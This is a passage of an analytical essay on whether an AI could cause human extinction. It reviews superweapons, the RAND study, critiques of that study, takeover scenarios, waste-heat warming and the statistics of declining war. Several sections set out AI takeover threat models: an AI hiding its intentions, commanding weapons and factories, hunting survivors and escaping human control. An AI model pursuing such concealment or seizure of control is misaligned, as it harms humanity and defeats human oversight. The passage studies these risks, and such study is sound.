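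Drexler later played down the scenario. In a 2004 paper, he and Chris Phoenix argued that tiny factories could make products without self-copying machines that can survive in the wild, so engineers would have no reason to build grey goo and were unlikely to create it by accident. Drexler also said he wished he had never used the term. He and Phoenix accepted that someone might build such machines on purpose, so their argument is less reassuring about a hostile superintelligence than about careless engineers.

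### Drones and superweapons

Drones can't copy themselves, but they could become very cheap. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a drone the size of a large beetle would take up about 16 cubic centimetres. Ten billion of them, more than one for every person alive, would fill 160,000 cubic metres, less than the volume of a large aircraft hangar. This shows that an attacker could hide a huge number of drones, but not that the drones could reach everyone. They would have to find people on every continent, many of them indoors, and their batteries would run out long before they crossed an ocean. A swarm would be far more dangerous to a single city than to humanity as a whole.

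In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) discuss "superweapons", which would give one state a decisive advantage over its rivals. They think some of these would let a state dominate its rivals without overcoming their nuclear deterrent. Their examples are a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys a country's critical infrastructure, exotic devices that disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, and advanced drones.

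Other superweapons could undermine nuclear deterrence. Sensors might reveal where nuclear submarines are hiding, or AI might locate every mobile missile launcher. A "fog of war machine" could deceive an enemy about what is happening, and a missile shield could stop an enemy from striking back. Whoever held such a weapon might be able to attack or threaten nuclear states without fearing retaliation. A superweapon could therefore help an AI take over the world without being more destructive than a nuclear bomb, or even killing anyone directly.

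In the table below, "possible" means that known science gives good reason to think something could work, although nobody has built it. "Conjectural" means that nobody has shown it could work as described.

| Weapon or danger | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear bombs | Existing | Nine states have them |
| Vastly larger nuclear arsenals | Possible | They need more industry, not new physics |
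| Antimatter bomb | Possible | Laboratories make antimatter, but only in tiny amounts |
| Diverted giant asteroid | Possible | NASA has moved a small one |
| Extreme waste heat | Possible | It follows from basic physics |
| Biological weapons | Existing | States have made them from known diseases |
| Engineered disease that could kill most people | Conjectural | Nobody has shown that one disease could have all the necessary properties |
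| Mirror bacteria | Possible | Mirror chemistry should work equally well, but scientists dispute how far they would spread |
| Grey goo | Conjectural | Nobody has a complete design |
| Armed drones with some AI guidance | Existing | Armies already use them |
| Huge swarms of insect-sized drones | Possible | Laboratories have flown individual robots of that size |
| Cyberweapon that disables a whole country | Possible | Hackers have already cut power to parts of Ukraine |
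| Electromagnetic-pulse weapons | Existing | High-altitude nuclear explosions produce the pulse, though more exotic devices are conjectural |
| Transparent ocean, tracking of every launcher, fog of war machine, complete missile shield | Conjectural | Nobody has shown that any of them would work reliably against a capable enemy |

### Weapons nobody has thought of

Hendrycks and colleagues end their list of superweapons with "unknown unknowns". MacAskill and Moorhouse say that technologies nobody has imagined "might be most of them". The usual evidence is that experts have failed to foresee such technologies before, as Rutherford did with atomic power. Mirror life is a more recent example. *Biological risk from the mirror world* reports that in 2010 the geneticist George Church at first told an interviewer that mirror pathogens could not infect people. In 2024 he and 37 other scientists signed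 a warning about mirror life.

Governments have long accepted that new kinds of weapon might appear. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined weapons of mass destruction to include any future weapon comparable in effect to an atomic bomb. In November 2026, 177 countries supported a resolution against developing new types of these weapons, according to Belarus's foreign ministry, cited in SB News' *UN adopted Belarus' resolution on preventing development of new types of WMD*.

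Critics can object that the argument is unfalsifiable, because however many searches fail, a believer can always say that a more intelligent mind could still find the weapon. Zhu makes the related policy objection that if dangers as remote as mirror life justified halting basic research, the same reasoning would justify restrictions across chemistry, physics and computer science.

A more precise version of the argument can avoid the first objection. Suppose one discovery in the past century, nuclear fission, greatly increased the destructive power of weapons, and such discoveries arrive at random, once a century on average. The chance of at least one more in the next century's worth of research would be 1 − e⁻¹, or 63%. If they arrive once every two centuries on average, the chance falls to 39%. One past discovery is far too little evidence to choose between these figures, but a long period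 of research without another would be a reason to lower them. A superintelligence might do a century's worth of research in much less time.

Physics also limits how surprising a new weapon could be. H. G. Wells wrote about atomic bombs in a novel published in 1914, because scientists already knew from radioactivity that atoms held enormous energy, though not how to release it quickly. Einstein's formula limits the energy a weapon of a given weight can carry to about a thousand times what fission can release. A weapon could exceed this only by setting off energy already in its surroundings. Physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere in this way. Because the fear involved a specific mechanism, they could test it, and they calculated that the atmosphere would not ignite.

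No similar formula limits how far a self-replicating weapon could spread. Mirror life requires no new physics, yet experts overlooked its dangers for years. An unknown weapon that could spread widely is therefore more plausible than one that releases far more energy than a nuclear bomb.

Unexpected discoveries can help defenders too. In 1935 British officials asked the physicist Robert Watson-Watt whether radio waves could serve as a "death ray". His assistant Arnold Wilkins calculated that they could not, but suggested using them to detect aircraft. Britain had a working chain of radar stations by the time war began.

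Past surprises in weapons development are good evidence that today's list of weapons is incomplete, but much weaker evidence that an undiscovered one could kill everyone, since no invention has ever done that. This record offers only limited reassurance, because nobody would have survived such an invention to record it.

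## Could any of these means kill everyone?

About 8.2 billion people live on six continents and thousands of islands, and around a thousand more spend each winter at research stations in Antarctica. A disaster that killed 9,999 of every 10,000 people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. For humanity to go extinct, those survivors would also have to die or become unable to raise children.

In May 2025, RAND researchers Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a study of whether an AI could kill everyone. Critics of the study reply that an AI would not need to do this in one attack, and others argue that it might kill everyone without attacking.

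### The RAND study

Vermeer summarised the work in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team's hypothesis was that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat", because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely scattered. The researchers counted only the death of everyone as extinction, not the collapse of civilisation. They asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. They looked for a counterexample in nuclear war, disease and climate change, which people often call threats to human survival.

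Even if an AI could launch all of the world's 12,000 or so nuclear warheads, the researchers expected some people to survive the explosions, the fallout and the cold that followed. There are too few warheads to hit everyone or to contaminate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. This finding applies to today's arsenals and would not cover a world in which automated industry had built many times more warheads.

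The researchers worried more about disease. They thought an engineered disease could probably kill nearly everyone it reached, and that an AI might spread it quickly around the world. The hard part would be infecting or otherwise killing communities that isolated themselves once they understood what was happening. The researchers could not determine whether extinction was likely in this case and did not rule it out.

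Some industrial gases could heat the Earth enough to kill everyone. They trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Ordinary global warming would not be enough, since people could move towards the poles. According to Scientific American, a few hundred million tons of these gases would leave nowhere on Earth habitable, which is less than the weight of plastic people make each year. The full RAND report, quoted at length in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), calls this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", but adds that it is unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it.

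Such a project would be hard to keep secret. In 2018 atmospheric scientists worked out that somebody was making a banned ozone-destroying gas, because emissions had risen by about 13,000 tons a year. RAND's case involves more than ten thousand times that amount. But detection would save people only if they could still shut the factories down.

The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things to cause extinction:

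- the aim of doing so;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or factories;
- the ability to get people to help it, and to hide what it was doing for long enough;
- the ability to carry on without people, because it would still have to reach the last survivors after society had collapsed.

They think an AI that lacked even one of these would fail, but that developers could create one with all of them, perhaps by accident. Today's systems clearly lack the last, because people run the power stations and repair the data centres. An AI that killed most of humanity now would probably lose its electricity before it could find the survivors.

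Studying three cases cannot show that no extinction scenario exists. The study left out several dangers that scientists take seriously, such as mirror bacteria, and any that nobody has thought of yet. It also considered its three dangers mainly one at a time, although the researchers accept that a capable attacker might combine them, so that each would need to kill fewer people. The study better supports the narrower claim that familiar weapons, used separately, would probably leave survivors. Vermeer himself writes that it is "not absurd" to say AI could one day kill everyone.

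### How many people would survive, and could they recover?

Other research on catastrophes mostly agrees with RAND about nuclear war. The main danger to people far from the explosions is a nuclear winter. Smoke from burning cities would rise above the clouds, where rain could not wash it out, and block sunlight for years. Crops would then fail even in countries that were not bombed. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025) reviews the estimates. Lili Xia and colleagues calculated in 2022 that the resulting famine could kill more than 2 billion people after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. However, Jon Reisner and colleagues found in 2019 that the fires would put much less soot into the upper air, which would make the famine less severe.

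More than a billion people survive under even the worse of these estimates. In Xia's model, Australia and New Zealand could still feed their people after the larger war. The models leave out some effects, such as fighting over food and the loss of fuel, fertiliser and trade. These could kill many more people, but the losses would do least harm to communities that already manage without such things. ÓhÉigeartaigh concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly, though it would leave humanity much less able to deal with another threat.

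Disease has a more troubling record. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed between 1% and 5% of the world's people, and epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas killed about 90% of the indigenous population. Neither came close to causing human extinction, and ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could do so alone. Isolation also protected people in 1918, when the governor of American Samoa turned away ships that might carry influenza. Nobody there died of it, while it killed about a fifth of the people in neighbouring Western Samoa. But nobody was deliberately spreading influenza to the islands it had missed, as a superintelligence might. Experts disagree widely about whether an engineered disease could kill everyone. Some call the chance extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk at 1 in 30 for the coming century.

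Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. To reduce humanity to 3,000 people, a disaster would have to kill all but one in every 2.7 million people alive today. There is some evidence that populations this small can recover. The first settlers of New Zealand, probably a few hundred Polynesians, had perhaps 100,000 descendants five centuries later. Wangjie Hu and colleagues argued in 2023 that the ancestors of modern humans once fell to about 1,280 breeding adults and stayed near that number for more than 100,000 years, though other geneticists dispute their method.

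The number of survivors matters less than who they are and where they live. If one person in 10,000 survived at random, a city of ten million would have a thousand survivors, but a village of 500 would probably have none. Many of the survivors would be alone, and most would never have grown their own food. Three thousand people on an island with farms and fishing boats would have a much better chance of lasting. The settlers of New Zealand, for example, arrived with crops and the skills to grow them, in a country full of animals that people had never hunted.

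Survivors might also die out later. The Sociable quotes the RAND team's warning that a small population would be "far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe". A natural one would probably not come for a long time. ÓhÉigeartaigh's review includes an estimate, based on how long the human genus has lasted, that the natural risk of extinction is below 1 in 870,000 per year. For most of that time people were few and had only stone tools. The estimate covers only natural hazards, though, and a world with abandoned nuclear plants, damaged soil or a hostile AI would be more dangerous than theirs.

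Hiding places help only if a disaster leaves some places habitable. Physicists have considered whether a particle accelerator could destroy the whole planet, for instance by creating a black hole or a form of matter that converts everything it touches into more of itself. However, particles from space constantly hit the Earth at far higher energies than accelerators produce, without destroying it. An AI might one day run experiments with no natural equivalent, but no accepted theory predicts that they would end the world.

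ÓhÉigeartaigh also points out that several of the worst mass extinctions came from combined stresses, some lasting thousands of years. The asteroid that killed the dinosaurs hit a planet already under strain from huge volcanic eruptions. Combined disasters are harder to model than single ones, so the reassuring results about single weapons only partly apply to them. Even so, ÓhÉigeartaigh calls the death of every human "a very high bar", and thinks technologies that do not exist yet are plausibly the greatest direct risk.

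### Killing people after taking control

In RAND's cases, the attacker must work in secret against governments that still function. An AI that had already taken control would face much less resistance.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that campaigns on such dangers, replies in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* (2025) that conquerors seldom kill everyone in the territory they want. They kill enough people to make the rest stop fighting. The Netherlands surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed 1,150 people in Rotterdam, about one in 8,000 of the country's 9 million people. Once an AI ruled, the Observatory argues, it could cause extinction "by any means and over any timespan".

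The German occupation of the Netherlands that followed supports the argument. The Nazis and their collaborators murdered more than 100,000 Dutch Jews, about three-quarters of the country's Jewish population. They could do this without a new kind of weapon because they controlled the police, the population registers and the railways. Still, thousands of people survived in hiding with the help of neighbours until Allied armies ended the occupation. If an AI ruled the whole world, there would be no outside army to rescue the people in hiding.

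An AI could take over in this way without being a superintelligence. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI could defeat all of us combined* that AIs with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources. If they acted together, they might win using only inventions that humans could have made.

Two of RAND's four requirements would no longer be difficult for an AI that had taken control. It would already command weapons and factories, and it could stop hiding its intentions. It would still need a reason to kill everyone and a way to manage without them. It could end its dependence on people slowly, by keeping them at work until robots could replace them.

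A search for survivors that fails for years could still end in extinction. Suppose 100 hidden communities remain, and each has a 5% chance of being destroyed every year. After ten years, about 60 would be left. After a century, there would probably be one or none, and after two centuries, the chance that any remained would be less than 1 in 200. Survivors would last longer if they founded new communities, and the number of communities would grow if they founded them faster than the AI destroyed them.

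A defender of the Observatory's article says in the discussion below it that an AI would have "billions of years" to carry out its plan. That assumes a nearly permanent takeover, which is a stronger assumption than a takeover alone. By the same arithmetic, if people had even a 1% chance of regaining control each year, they would have a 63% chance of doing so within a century. The AI's goals might also change, or rival AIs might fight each other.

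One reader complained that the Observatory had changed the question, since RAND had set out to study ways of killing everyone and had never denied that an AI might seize power. That is a fair defence of the study, but anyone asking whether AI could lead to extinction has to consider both questions, and the Observatory shows that RAND answered only one. The Observatory does not show that an AI could take control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that already had bombers, tanks and soldiers in the country, whereas an AI would have to acquire its forces from people who might notice.

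Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, finds this gap in the wider literature. Arguments for a sudden AI takeover usually treat catastrophe as the default result of building a misaligned superintelligence, without spelling out the physical steps. Chin's diagram of the route to extinction uses an example from a work of fiction. The gap does not make the argument wrong if Yudkowsky and Soares's chess comparison holds, but it prevents anyone from checking the steps one by one, as they can with RAND's cases.

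Humans could also lose control without a coup. In Chin's other scenario, AI takes over so much paid work that people can no longer afford food and shelter. Imagining the Digital Future's *Algorithms used to align AIs with their human principals don't work 100%* suggests that humans might lose control without noticing and then "gradually dwindle in number over the course of a generation". Even if every couple had only one child, the population would halve each generation and take about 21 generations, or more than 600 years, to fall from 8.2 billion to a few thousand. For humanity to disappear within one generation, people would have to stop having children almost completely or die in enormous numbers from hunger or another cause.

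### Extinction as a side effect

RAND's researchers thought human extinction implausible "unless an actor was intentionally seeking that outcome". Many people who fear superintelligence disagree, because they expect it to kill people in the course of doing something else.

Torres (2017), in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously*, compares humanity to an ant colony on a building site. Yudkowsky and Soares similarly compare it to orangutans in a forest that people want to clear. Soares says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that when an indifferent AI uses the world's resources, "we tend to die as a side effect".

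The comparison of humans to ants on a building site explains how a powerful agent could kill without malice, but it is weak evidence for extinction. Builders destroy the ants on their site, but colonies elsewhere survive. Humans have covered much of the land with farms, roads and cities, yet biologists estimate that 20 quadrillion ants are still alive. Humans have driven many species to extinction by taking their habitat, but usually ones that lived in only a few places. To wipe out a species as widespread as humans by accident, an AI would have to change conditions over the whole planet.

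Soares suggests in *But why would the AI kill us?* that an AI might kill everyone for the energy in living things. His rough estimate, which he says he has not checked for years, is that burning everything alive on a square metre of land would yield about as much energy as ten days of sunlight there. That would be a small gain, available only once. The AI would have a much stronger reason to take the land itself and the sunlight that falls on it every day, or to build industry so large that people could not live beside it.

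ÓhÉigeartaigh describes a similar danger, in which an AI indifferent to human survival alters the environment on a large scale. In RAND's cases, the main obstacle for an AI that wanted to kill everyone is finding the last survivors. A change in the climate would avoid this obstacle because it would reach them wherever they were.

### How much industry would overheat the Earth?

Almost all the energy that people use ends up as heat, so power stations, cars and computers warm their surroundings whether or not they release greenhouse gases. At present this hardly matters. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) puts the world's waste heat at about 0.04 watts per square metre, compared with about 2.7 trapped by the greenhouse gases that people have added.

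Waste heat would matter if industry grew enough. The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, according to figures in Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*. To add a tenth to the heat from the Sun, industry would have to use

(0.1 × 1.2 × 10¹⁷) ÷ (2 × 10¹³) = 600

times as much energy as people use now. If energy use doubled every year, this would take about nine years, since 2⁹ is 512.

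The planet would warm until it radiated the extra heat into space. A body's radiation rises with the fourth power of its temperature, measured from absolute zero, so a tenth more heat multiplies the temperature by

1.1^(1/4) ≈ 1.024.

Seen from space, the Earth radiates like an object at 255 kelvin (−18°C), and 2.4% of that is about 6 degrees. Balbi and Lingam apply the formula to the average surface temperature of about 288 kelvin, which gives 7 degrees. When they tested their formula on heavily industrialised regions, it gave 0.36 degrees of warming, while detailed climate simulations gave 0.44 to 0.54. The formula is therefore roughly right for small amounts of heat, but may underestimate the warming.

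| Energy use compared with today | Addition to the Sun's heat | Warming before feedbacks | Years, if use doubles annually |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75 times | 1.25% | under 1°C | 6 |
| 600 times | 10% | 6–7°C | 9 |
| 1,200 times | 20% | 12–13°C | 10 |
| 2,400 times | 40% | 22–25°C | 11 |
| 4,800 times | 80% | 40–46°C | 12 |

Feedbacks would make the warming worse. Warmer air, for example, holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air traps about 4 watts per square metre and probably warms the planet by 2.5 to 4 degrees once the feedbacks have acted. Adding a tenth to the heat the Sun provides would contribute about 24 watts per square metre, six times as much as doubling the carbon dioxide. If the climate responded in proportion, the warming would be 15 degrees or more, although nobody can be confident about conditions so far outside what scientists have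 measured. The oceans would delay the warming by a few years for the surface water and by centuries for the depths.

A rise of 6 or 7 degrees would be a global catastrophe, but people could survive it in cooler regions. Steven Sherwood and Matthew Huber calculated in 2010 that warming of about 7 degrees would begin to make some places too hot and humid for a person to survive outdoors, even resting in the shade. At 11 or 12 degrees, these places would include the areas where most people now live. Polar land would still be habitable, so industry would have to keep growing beyond 600 times its present size for the example to end in extinction. By Nachtrieb and Smith's formula, the average surface temperature would reach the boiling point of water in a little over 300 years if energy use grew by 3% a year, and in about 14 years if it doubled annually.

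Doubling every year is the boldest assumption. World energy use has grown by about 2% a year since 1964, and at that rate it would take some 300 years to reach 600 times today's level. Annual doubling would require machines that could duplicate the world's mines, factories and power stations every year. Some economists think robots could eventually do this, but nobody has built an industry that copies itself without human workers, even slowly.

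The example also depends on fusion, or some other energy source just as large, and no fusion plant yet supplies electricity to the public. At 600 times today's consumption, the coal, oil, gas and uranium that Nachtrieb and Smith list would run out in less than two years. The deuterium in seawater, a form of hydrogen that could fuel fusion power stations, would last about 40 million years.

Solar power would be less dangerous, because much of the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. Solar panels add heat mainly by absorbing light that the ground would have reflected. By Balbi and Lingam's formula, panels that reflect a tenth of the light could add about a fifth as much heat as fusion plants with the same output. But to supply 600 times the energy people use now, panels with today's efficiency of around 20% would have to cover nearly two-thirds of the planet's surface, including oceans.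 That would leave little light for crops, so people might starve.

An AI might also limit the heat for its own reasons. Computers need cooling, and factories in space could use more sunlight without warming the Earth. Balbi and Lingam consider slower growth, expansion into space, and collapse as possible futures for any industrial species. Extinction would follow only if the machines could tolerate more heat than people can, and if growth on Earth suited them better than the alternatives. The first condition is easy to meet, since ordinary computer chips run at temperatures that would kill a person. The second depends on how many resources each option would take, which nobody can estimate yet, and on whether the AI gave any weight to human lives.

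Finally, the example assumes that nobody stops the growth. After six years of doubling, the planet would have warmed by less than one degree, but industry would be using about 75 times as much energy as humanity does today. People would see the factories years before the heat became deadly, and the heat would kill them only if they had already lost the power to shut the factories down.

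## Has human violence declined?

The counterargument from history depends on whether violence has declined. Steven Pinker argued that it has in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), which covers violence ranging from tribal raids and world wars to the spanking of children. He thinks the decline was uneven, and warns in the preface that it is "not guaranteed to continue". Statisticians have mostly argued about war, because one great war can kill more people than decades of murder.

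### Pinker's figures

Pinker usually measures violence as a rate, such as the number of violent deaths each year for every 100,000 people.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in war, per 100,000 people a year | About 520 in 27 societies without a state | About 60 worldwide in the 20th century |
| Violent deaths as a share of all deaths | About 15% at 21 archaeological sites | About 3% worldwide in the 20th century |
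| Homicides, per 100,000 people a year | About 110 in 14th-century Oxford | About 1 in western Europe today |
| Battle deaths worldwide, per 100,000 people a year | About 300 during the Second World War | Below 1 in the early 2000s |

The 20th-century figures in the first two rows include both world wars and the genocides and famines that governments caused. Pinker attributes the decline to strong states, trade, the growing influence of women, contact with strangers through reading and travel, and the wider use of reason.

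The homicide figures rest on good evidence, because courts and coroners in parts of Europe kept records of killings from the Middle Ages on. Pinker found that homicide rates in European countries fell to between a tenth and a fiftieth of their late medieval level. Homicide still kills more people than war in most years. The United Nations counted about 458,000 homicides worldwide in 2021.

The evidence on societies without a state is much weaker. At Pinker's archaeological sites, the share of deaths caused by violence ranges from 0% to 60%. Semafor's *Conflicts at highest level since WWII* (2026) notes that anthropologists have disputed his claims. One of them, Brian Ferguson, argued in 2013 that Pinker's list favours unusually violent places. Even if the true average were half of Pinker's figure, it would be more than twice the 20th century's 3%, but nobody knows how large the bias is.

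Battle deaths have fallen since the Second World War, though unevenly. The yearly rate was still above 20 per 100,000 at the height of the Korean War. Anita Gohdes and Megan Price argued that the downward trend was spurious. Lacina and Gleditsch (2013), in *The Waning of War is Real*, replied that errors in the data could explain the trend only under very strong assumptions. Deaths may have fallen faster than violence, however, because better military medicine now often saves soldiers who would once have died of their wounds.

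The historian John Lewis Gaddis coined the phrase "long peace" in 1986 for the period since 1945, in which the great powers have not fought a direct war with each other. Some scholars date it from 1953 instead, because Chinese and American troops fought each other in Korea. Scholars disagree on statistical grounds about whether the long peace reflects a lasting change or good luck.

### Fat tails

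The sizes of wars have a fat tail, which means that rare, enormous wars account for much of the total. Human heights, by contrast, cluster closely around their average, so extreme heights are almost impossible. Michael Spagat, an economist who studies war, writes in Sense About Science USA's *Is the Risk of War Declining?* (2015) that he would bet his house against a student taller than 7 feet 6 inches ever walking into his classroom. If heights followed the same pattern as wars, he writes, he might meet an eight-foot student once in his career.

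Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist and Quaker pacifist, discovered this pattern in the 1940s. He found that the number of wars of size x is roughly proportional to

x^(−α),

where α is a constant. Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2019), in *Changepoint analysis of historical battle deaths*, give Richardson's value of α as about 1.5 for conflicts with more than 1,000 dead. With that value, a war at least ten times as large is only about three times as rare, and one at least a hundred times as large is ten times as rare. In Richardson's data, 2% of the wars caused 80% of the deaths.

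A fat tail makes a quiet period hard to interpret. Murders are so numerous that a large fall in the yearly total almost certainly reflects a real change. Most war deaths come from a handful of wars, so a few decades may pass without a war that large even if the danger hasn't changed. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, a reply to an early essay by the statistician Nassim Nicholas Taleb, Pinker points out that other kinds of violence don't follow this pattern. Nobody expects slave auctions or human sacrifice to return suddenly and on a massive scale.

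### Two thousand years of wars

*On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015) is the most ambitious challenge to the claim that war has declined. It covers 565 conflicts that each killed more than 3,000 people, from Boudicca's revolt against the Romans in 60 AD to the war against Islamic State. It also includes mass killings by governments, such as Stalin's and Mao's.

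To measure how fat the tail is, they took the conflicts above a high threshold and estimated the chance that one exceeds it by more than w deaths:

(1 + ξw/σ)^(−1/ξ).

Here σ sets the scale and ξ measures how fat the tail is. If ξ is 1 or more, the distribution has no finite average, so the average of the recorded wars would tend to keep growing as more wars took place. Cirillo and Taleb estimated ξ at about 1.5. To check this, they ran 100,000 trials, each randomly removing up to a tenth of the conflicts above the threshold, and ξ stayed above 1 in more than 99% of them.

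The true average can't be infinite, because no war can kill more people than there are. Cirillo and Taleb dealt with this by converting each death toll Y into

L − H × ln((H − Y) ÷ (H − L)),

where L is the threshold and H is the world's population, 7.2 billion when they wrote. The formula hardly changes the wars that have happened: the Second World War's 73 million deaths become 73.4 million. A war that killed half of humanity would go from 3.6 billion to about 5 billion, and one that killed everyone would become infinitely large. They fitted the curve to the converted numbers and then converted the result back.

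When death tolls are scaled to today's population, conflicts that killed at least 145,000 people have an average toll of about 18 million in the historical record. Cirillo and Taleb's corrected average is about 37 million. The record alone therefore understates the average by about half, because it is too short to contain enough of the worst conflicts. This result is about the size of wars and could be true even if wars have become rarer.

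Their case against the long peace depends on timing. Wars that killed at least 5 million people came 93 years apart on average, and the gaps typically differed from that average by 114 years. Suppose such wars strike at random at a constant rate of one every 93 years. The chance of 60 years without one is

e^(−60/93) ≈ 0.52,

or 52%. A quiet spell of that length would be about as surprising as a coin landing heads, so it proves little. If the quiet has lasted for the 81 years since 1945, the chance is still 42%. It would take about 279 quiet years to bring it below 5%, the level at which researchers usually reject a hypothesis.

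The 52% may be too high, though. The gaps between wars typically differ from their average by 114 years, but would differ by only about 68 if wars occurred at random at a constant rate. This suggests that the rate has not been constant for 2,000 years. The ancient world had far fewer people who could die in wars, and only 61 of the 565 conflicts date from before 1500, probably because many records are lost. Cirillo and Taleb doubt that historians have missed many wars with millions of dead, at least in Europe, Asia and Africa. But if the rate was higher in recent centuries than the average, the quiet since 1945 is more surprising than 52% implies.

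The period may not have been quiet if indirect deaths from war are counted. The International Rescue Committee, an aid organisation, estimated that war in the Democratic Republic of Congo and its aftermath caused 5.4 million deaths between 1998 and 2007, mostly from disease and hunger. Other researchers think the figure is much too high.

### Spagat and Pinker's reply

In a 2016 reply to Cirillo and Taleb in the statistics magazine *Significance*, Spagat and Pinker argued that ruling out a change after the Second World War requires directly comparing the periods before and after it.

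Spagat (2017), in *Pinker versus Taleb*, uses a coin to show how a test of a long series can miss a recent change. Suppose a coin lands heads 250 times in 500 tosses, is then bent, and lands heads 35 times in the next 50. The total is 285 heads in 550 tosses, close enough to the fair-coin average of 275 that a test of the whole series would not detect the change. A test of the last 50 tosses alone would detect it, because a fair coin gives a result at least that lopsided less than 1% of the time. Similarly, a model of 2,000 years of war could fit well even if the last 70 years were different.

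Spagat also objects that Cirillo and Taleb assumed there was no trend, found that the data did not contradict this assumption, and then concluded that there was no trend. When he gave his talk, they had refused to share their data, so nobody could check the list.

Even a direct comparison would take a very long time to settle whether the rate of war has fallen. In Spagat's example, wars that kill at least 10 million people came once a century on average until 1945, and once every 500 years after that. The chance of 80 years without such a war would be 45% at the old rate and 85% at the new one. Someone who began by thinking the two rates equally likely should now put the chance of the lower rate at about 65%. The long peace is therefore only weak evidence that war has become less likely.

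Judging by the dates and sizes of wars alone, Spagat calls the debate more or less a "dead heat", but the wider evidence persuades him that war has declined. If a losing team wins four games in a row just after hiring a famous coach and several good players, it would be foolish to ignore the new coach. Spagat thinks the European Union, treaties against aggressive war, lower military spending and less conscription are changes of this kind. Pinker adds that territorial conquest had almost disappeared and that rich democracies no longer planned wars against each other.

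Later events have weakened some of this evidence. In *Fooled by Belligerence*, Pinker doubted that the chance of Russia invading Europe was as high as in earlier decades. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and several European countries have brought back conscription. These events show that some of the changes he and Spagat relied on can be reversed. The invasion does not prove that Pinker misjudged the odds, because unlikely events can still happen.

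### Did anything change after 1945?

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado, tested whether the years after 1945 would be unusual if nothing had changed, a comparison that Cirillo and Taleb had left out. He used a public list of 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, in which a new war began every 1.91 years on average. For the test, he built a model in which wars start at random at a constant rate and their sizes follow a fat-tailed distribution.

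The decades of relative peace after the Second World War were not unusual enough to rule out luck. *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) reports that a model's simulated histories often contained stretches as quiet as 1940 to 2003, when only five large wars began, or one every 12.8 years. The long peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before researchers could tell from the numbers alone that it differed from the earlier pattern. Clauset said in an interview with Nautilus, *Why our postwar long peace is fragile*, that a model with more information, such as who fought and why, might reveal a difference sooner.

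A simpler calculation shows why the wait is so long. In another widely used list, by the political scientist Kristian Gleditsch, 362 wars began between 1816 and 1945. Only the two world wars killed as large a share of humanity as the First World War did. If each of the 212 wars from 1946 to 2007 had the same chance of growing that large, the chance that none of them would is

(1 − 2/362)^212 ≈ 0.31.

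Clauset does not claim to have proved that the danger is unchanged. Spagat points out that the same data would not rule out a steady decline.

Fagan and colleagues used a computer program to find the points at which the sizes of wars changed, because researchers who pick a date themselves may pick one that suits their theory. The program splits a list of wars, ordered by starting date, into periods whose wars have different sizes. It penalizes each extra split so that it doesn't count every fluctuation as a change. The team first tested many versions on artificial data with known changes. Most of them failed, so the team combined the two best and had most confidence in changes that both found.

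In the real data, the clearest changes came around 1910 and 1950, with others around the 1830s and 1994. The first two dates enclose both world wars. This supports the idea that wars became smaller after 1950, but it also suggests that the first half of the 20th century was exceptionally violent. The later decline may therefore have been a return to normal, which would be less reassuring than a new kind of peace. The method detects sudden changes, so it could miss a gradual decline of the kind Pinker describes.

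Other researchers have found different dates. Nils Lid Hjort, a Norwegian statistician who allowed for only one change, found that 1965 was the most likely year. Spagat and Stijn van Weezel compared the periods before and after both 1945 and 1950. They found evidence of a decline for some definitions of a large war, and it was stronger with 1950 as the dividing line. Two of the period's deadliest wars, the Korean War and the final phase of the Chinese civil war, began between those dates, so moving the line to 1950 shifts them from the later period to the earlier one.

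### Deaths or death rates?

The answer also depends on whether researchers measure a war's size by its deaths or by its deaths as a share of the world's population. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used both measures on 570 wars from 1816 to 2007. For each possible turning point, he estimated the probability that wars above a given size made up a smaller share of all wars afterwards than before. When he used the number of deaths, the average probability of a decline never rose above 37%. When he divided deaths by population, it exceeded 66% for every turning point from 1940 onwards, and the most likely turning point was 1947. For most sizes, large wars after 1947 were about half as common as expected from the earlier record.

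Both results can be true because the world's population has more than tripled since 1940. If wars killed as many people as before, each person's risk of dying in one would have fallen by more than two-thirds.

Ranking wars by the share of humanity killed, rather than by the number of deaths, can reverse the order of the worst ones. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, the Second World War killed 73 million people, or 3.2% of humanity. The An Lushan rebellion in eighth-century China killed 13 million, but that was 5.4% of the people then alive. The same shares of today's population would be about 260 million and 440 million. However, the Chinese figure comes partly from tax censuses, whose counts may have fallen because the rebellion drove away the tax collectors. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth as high.

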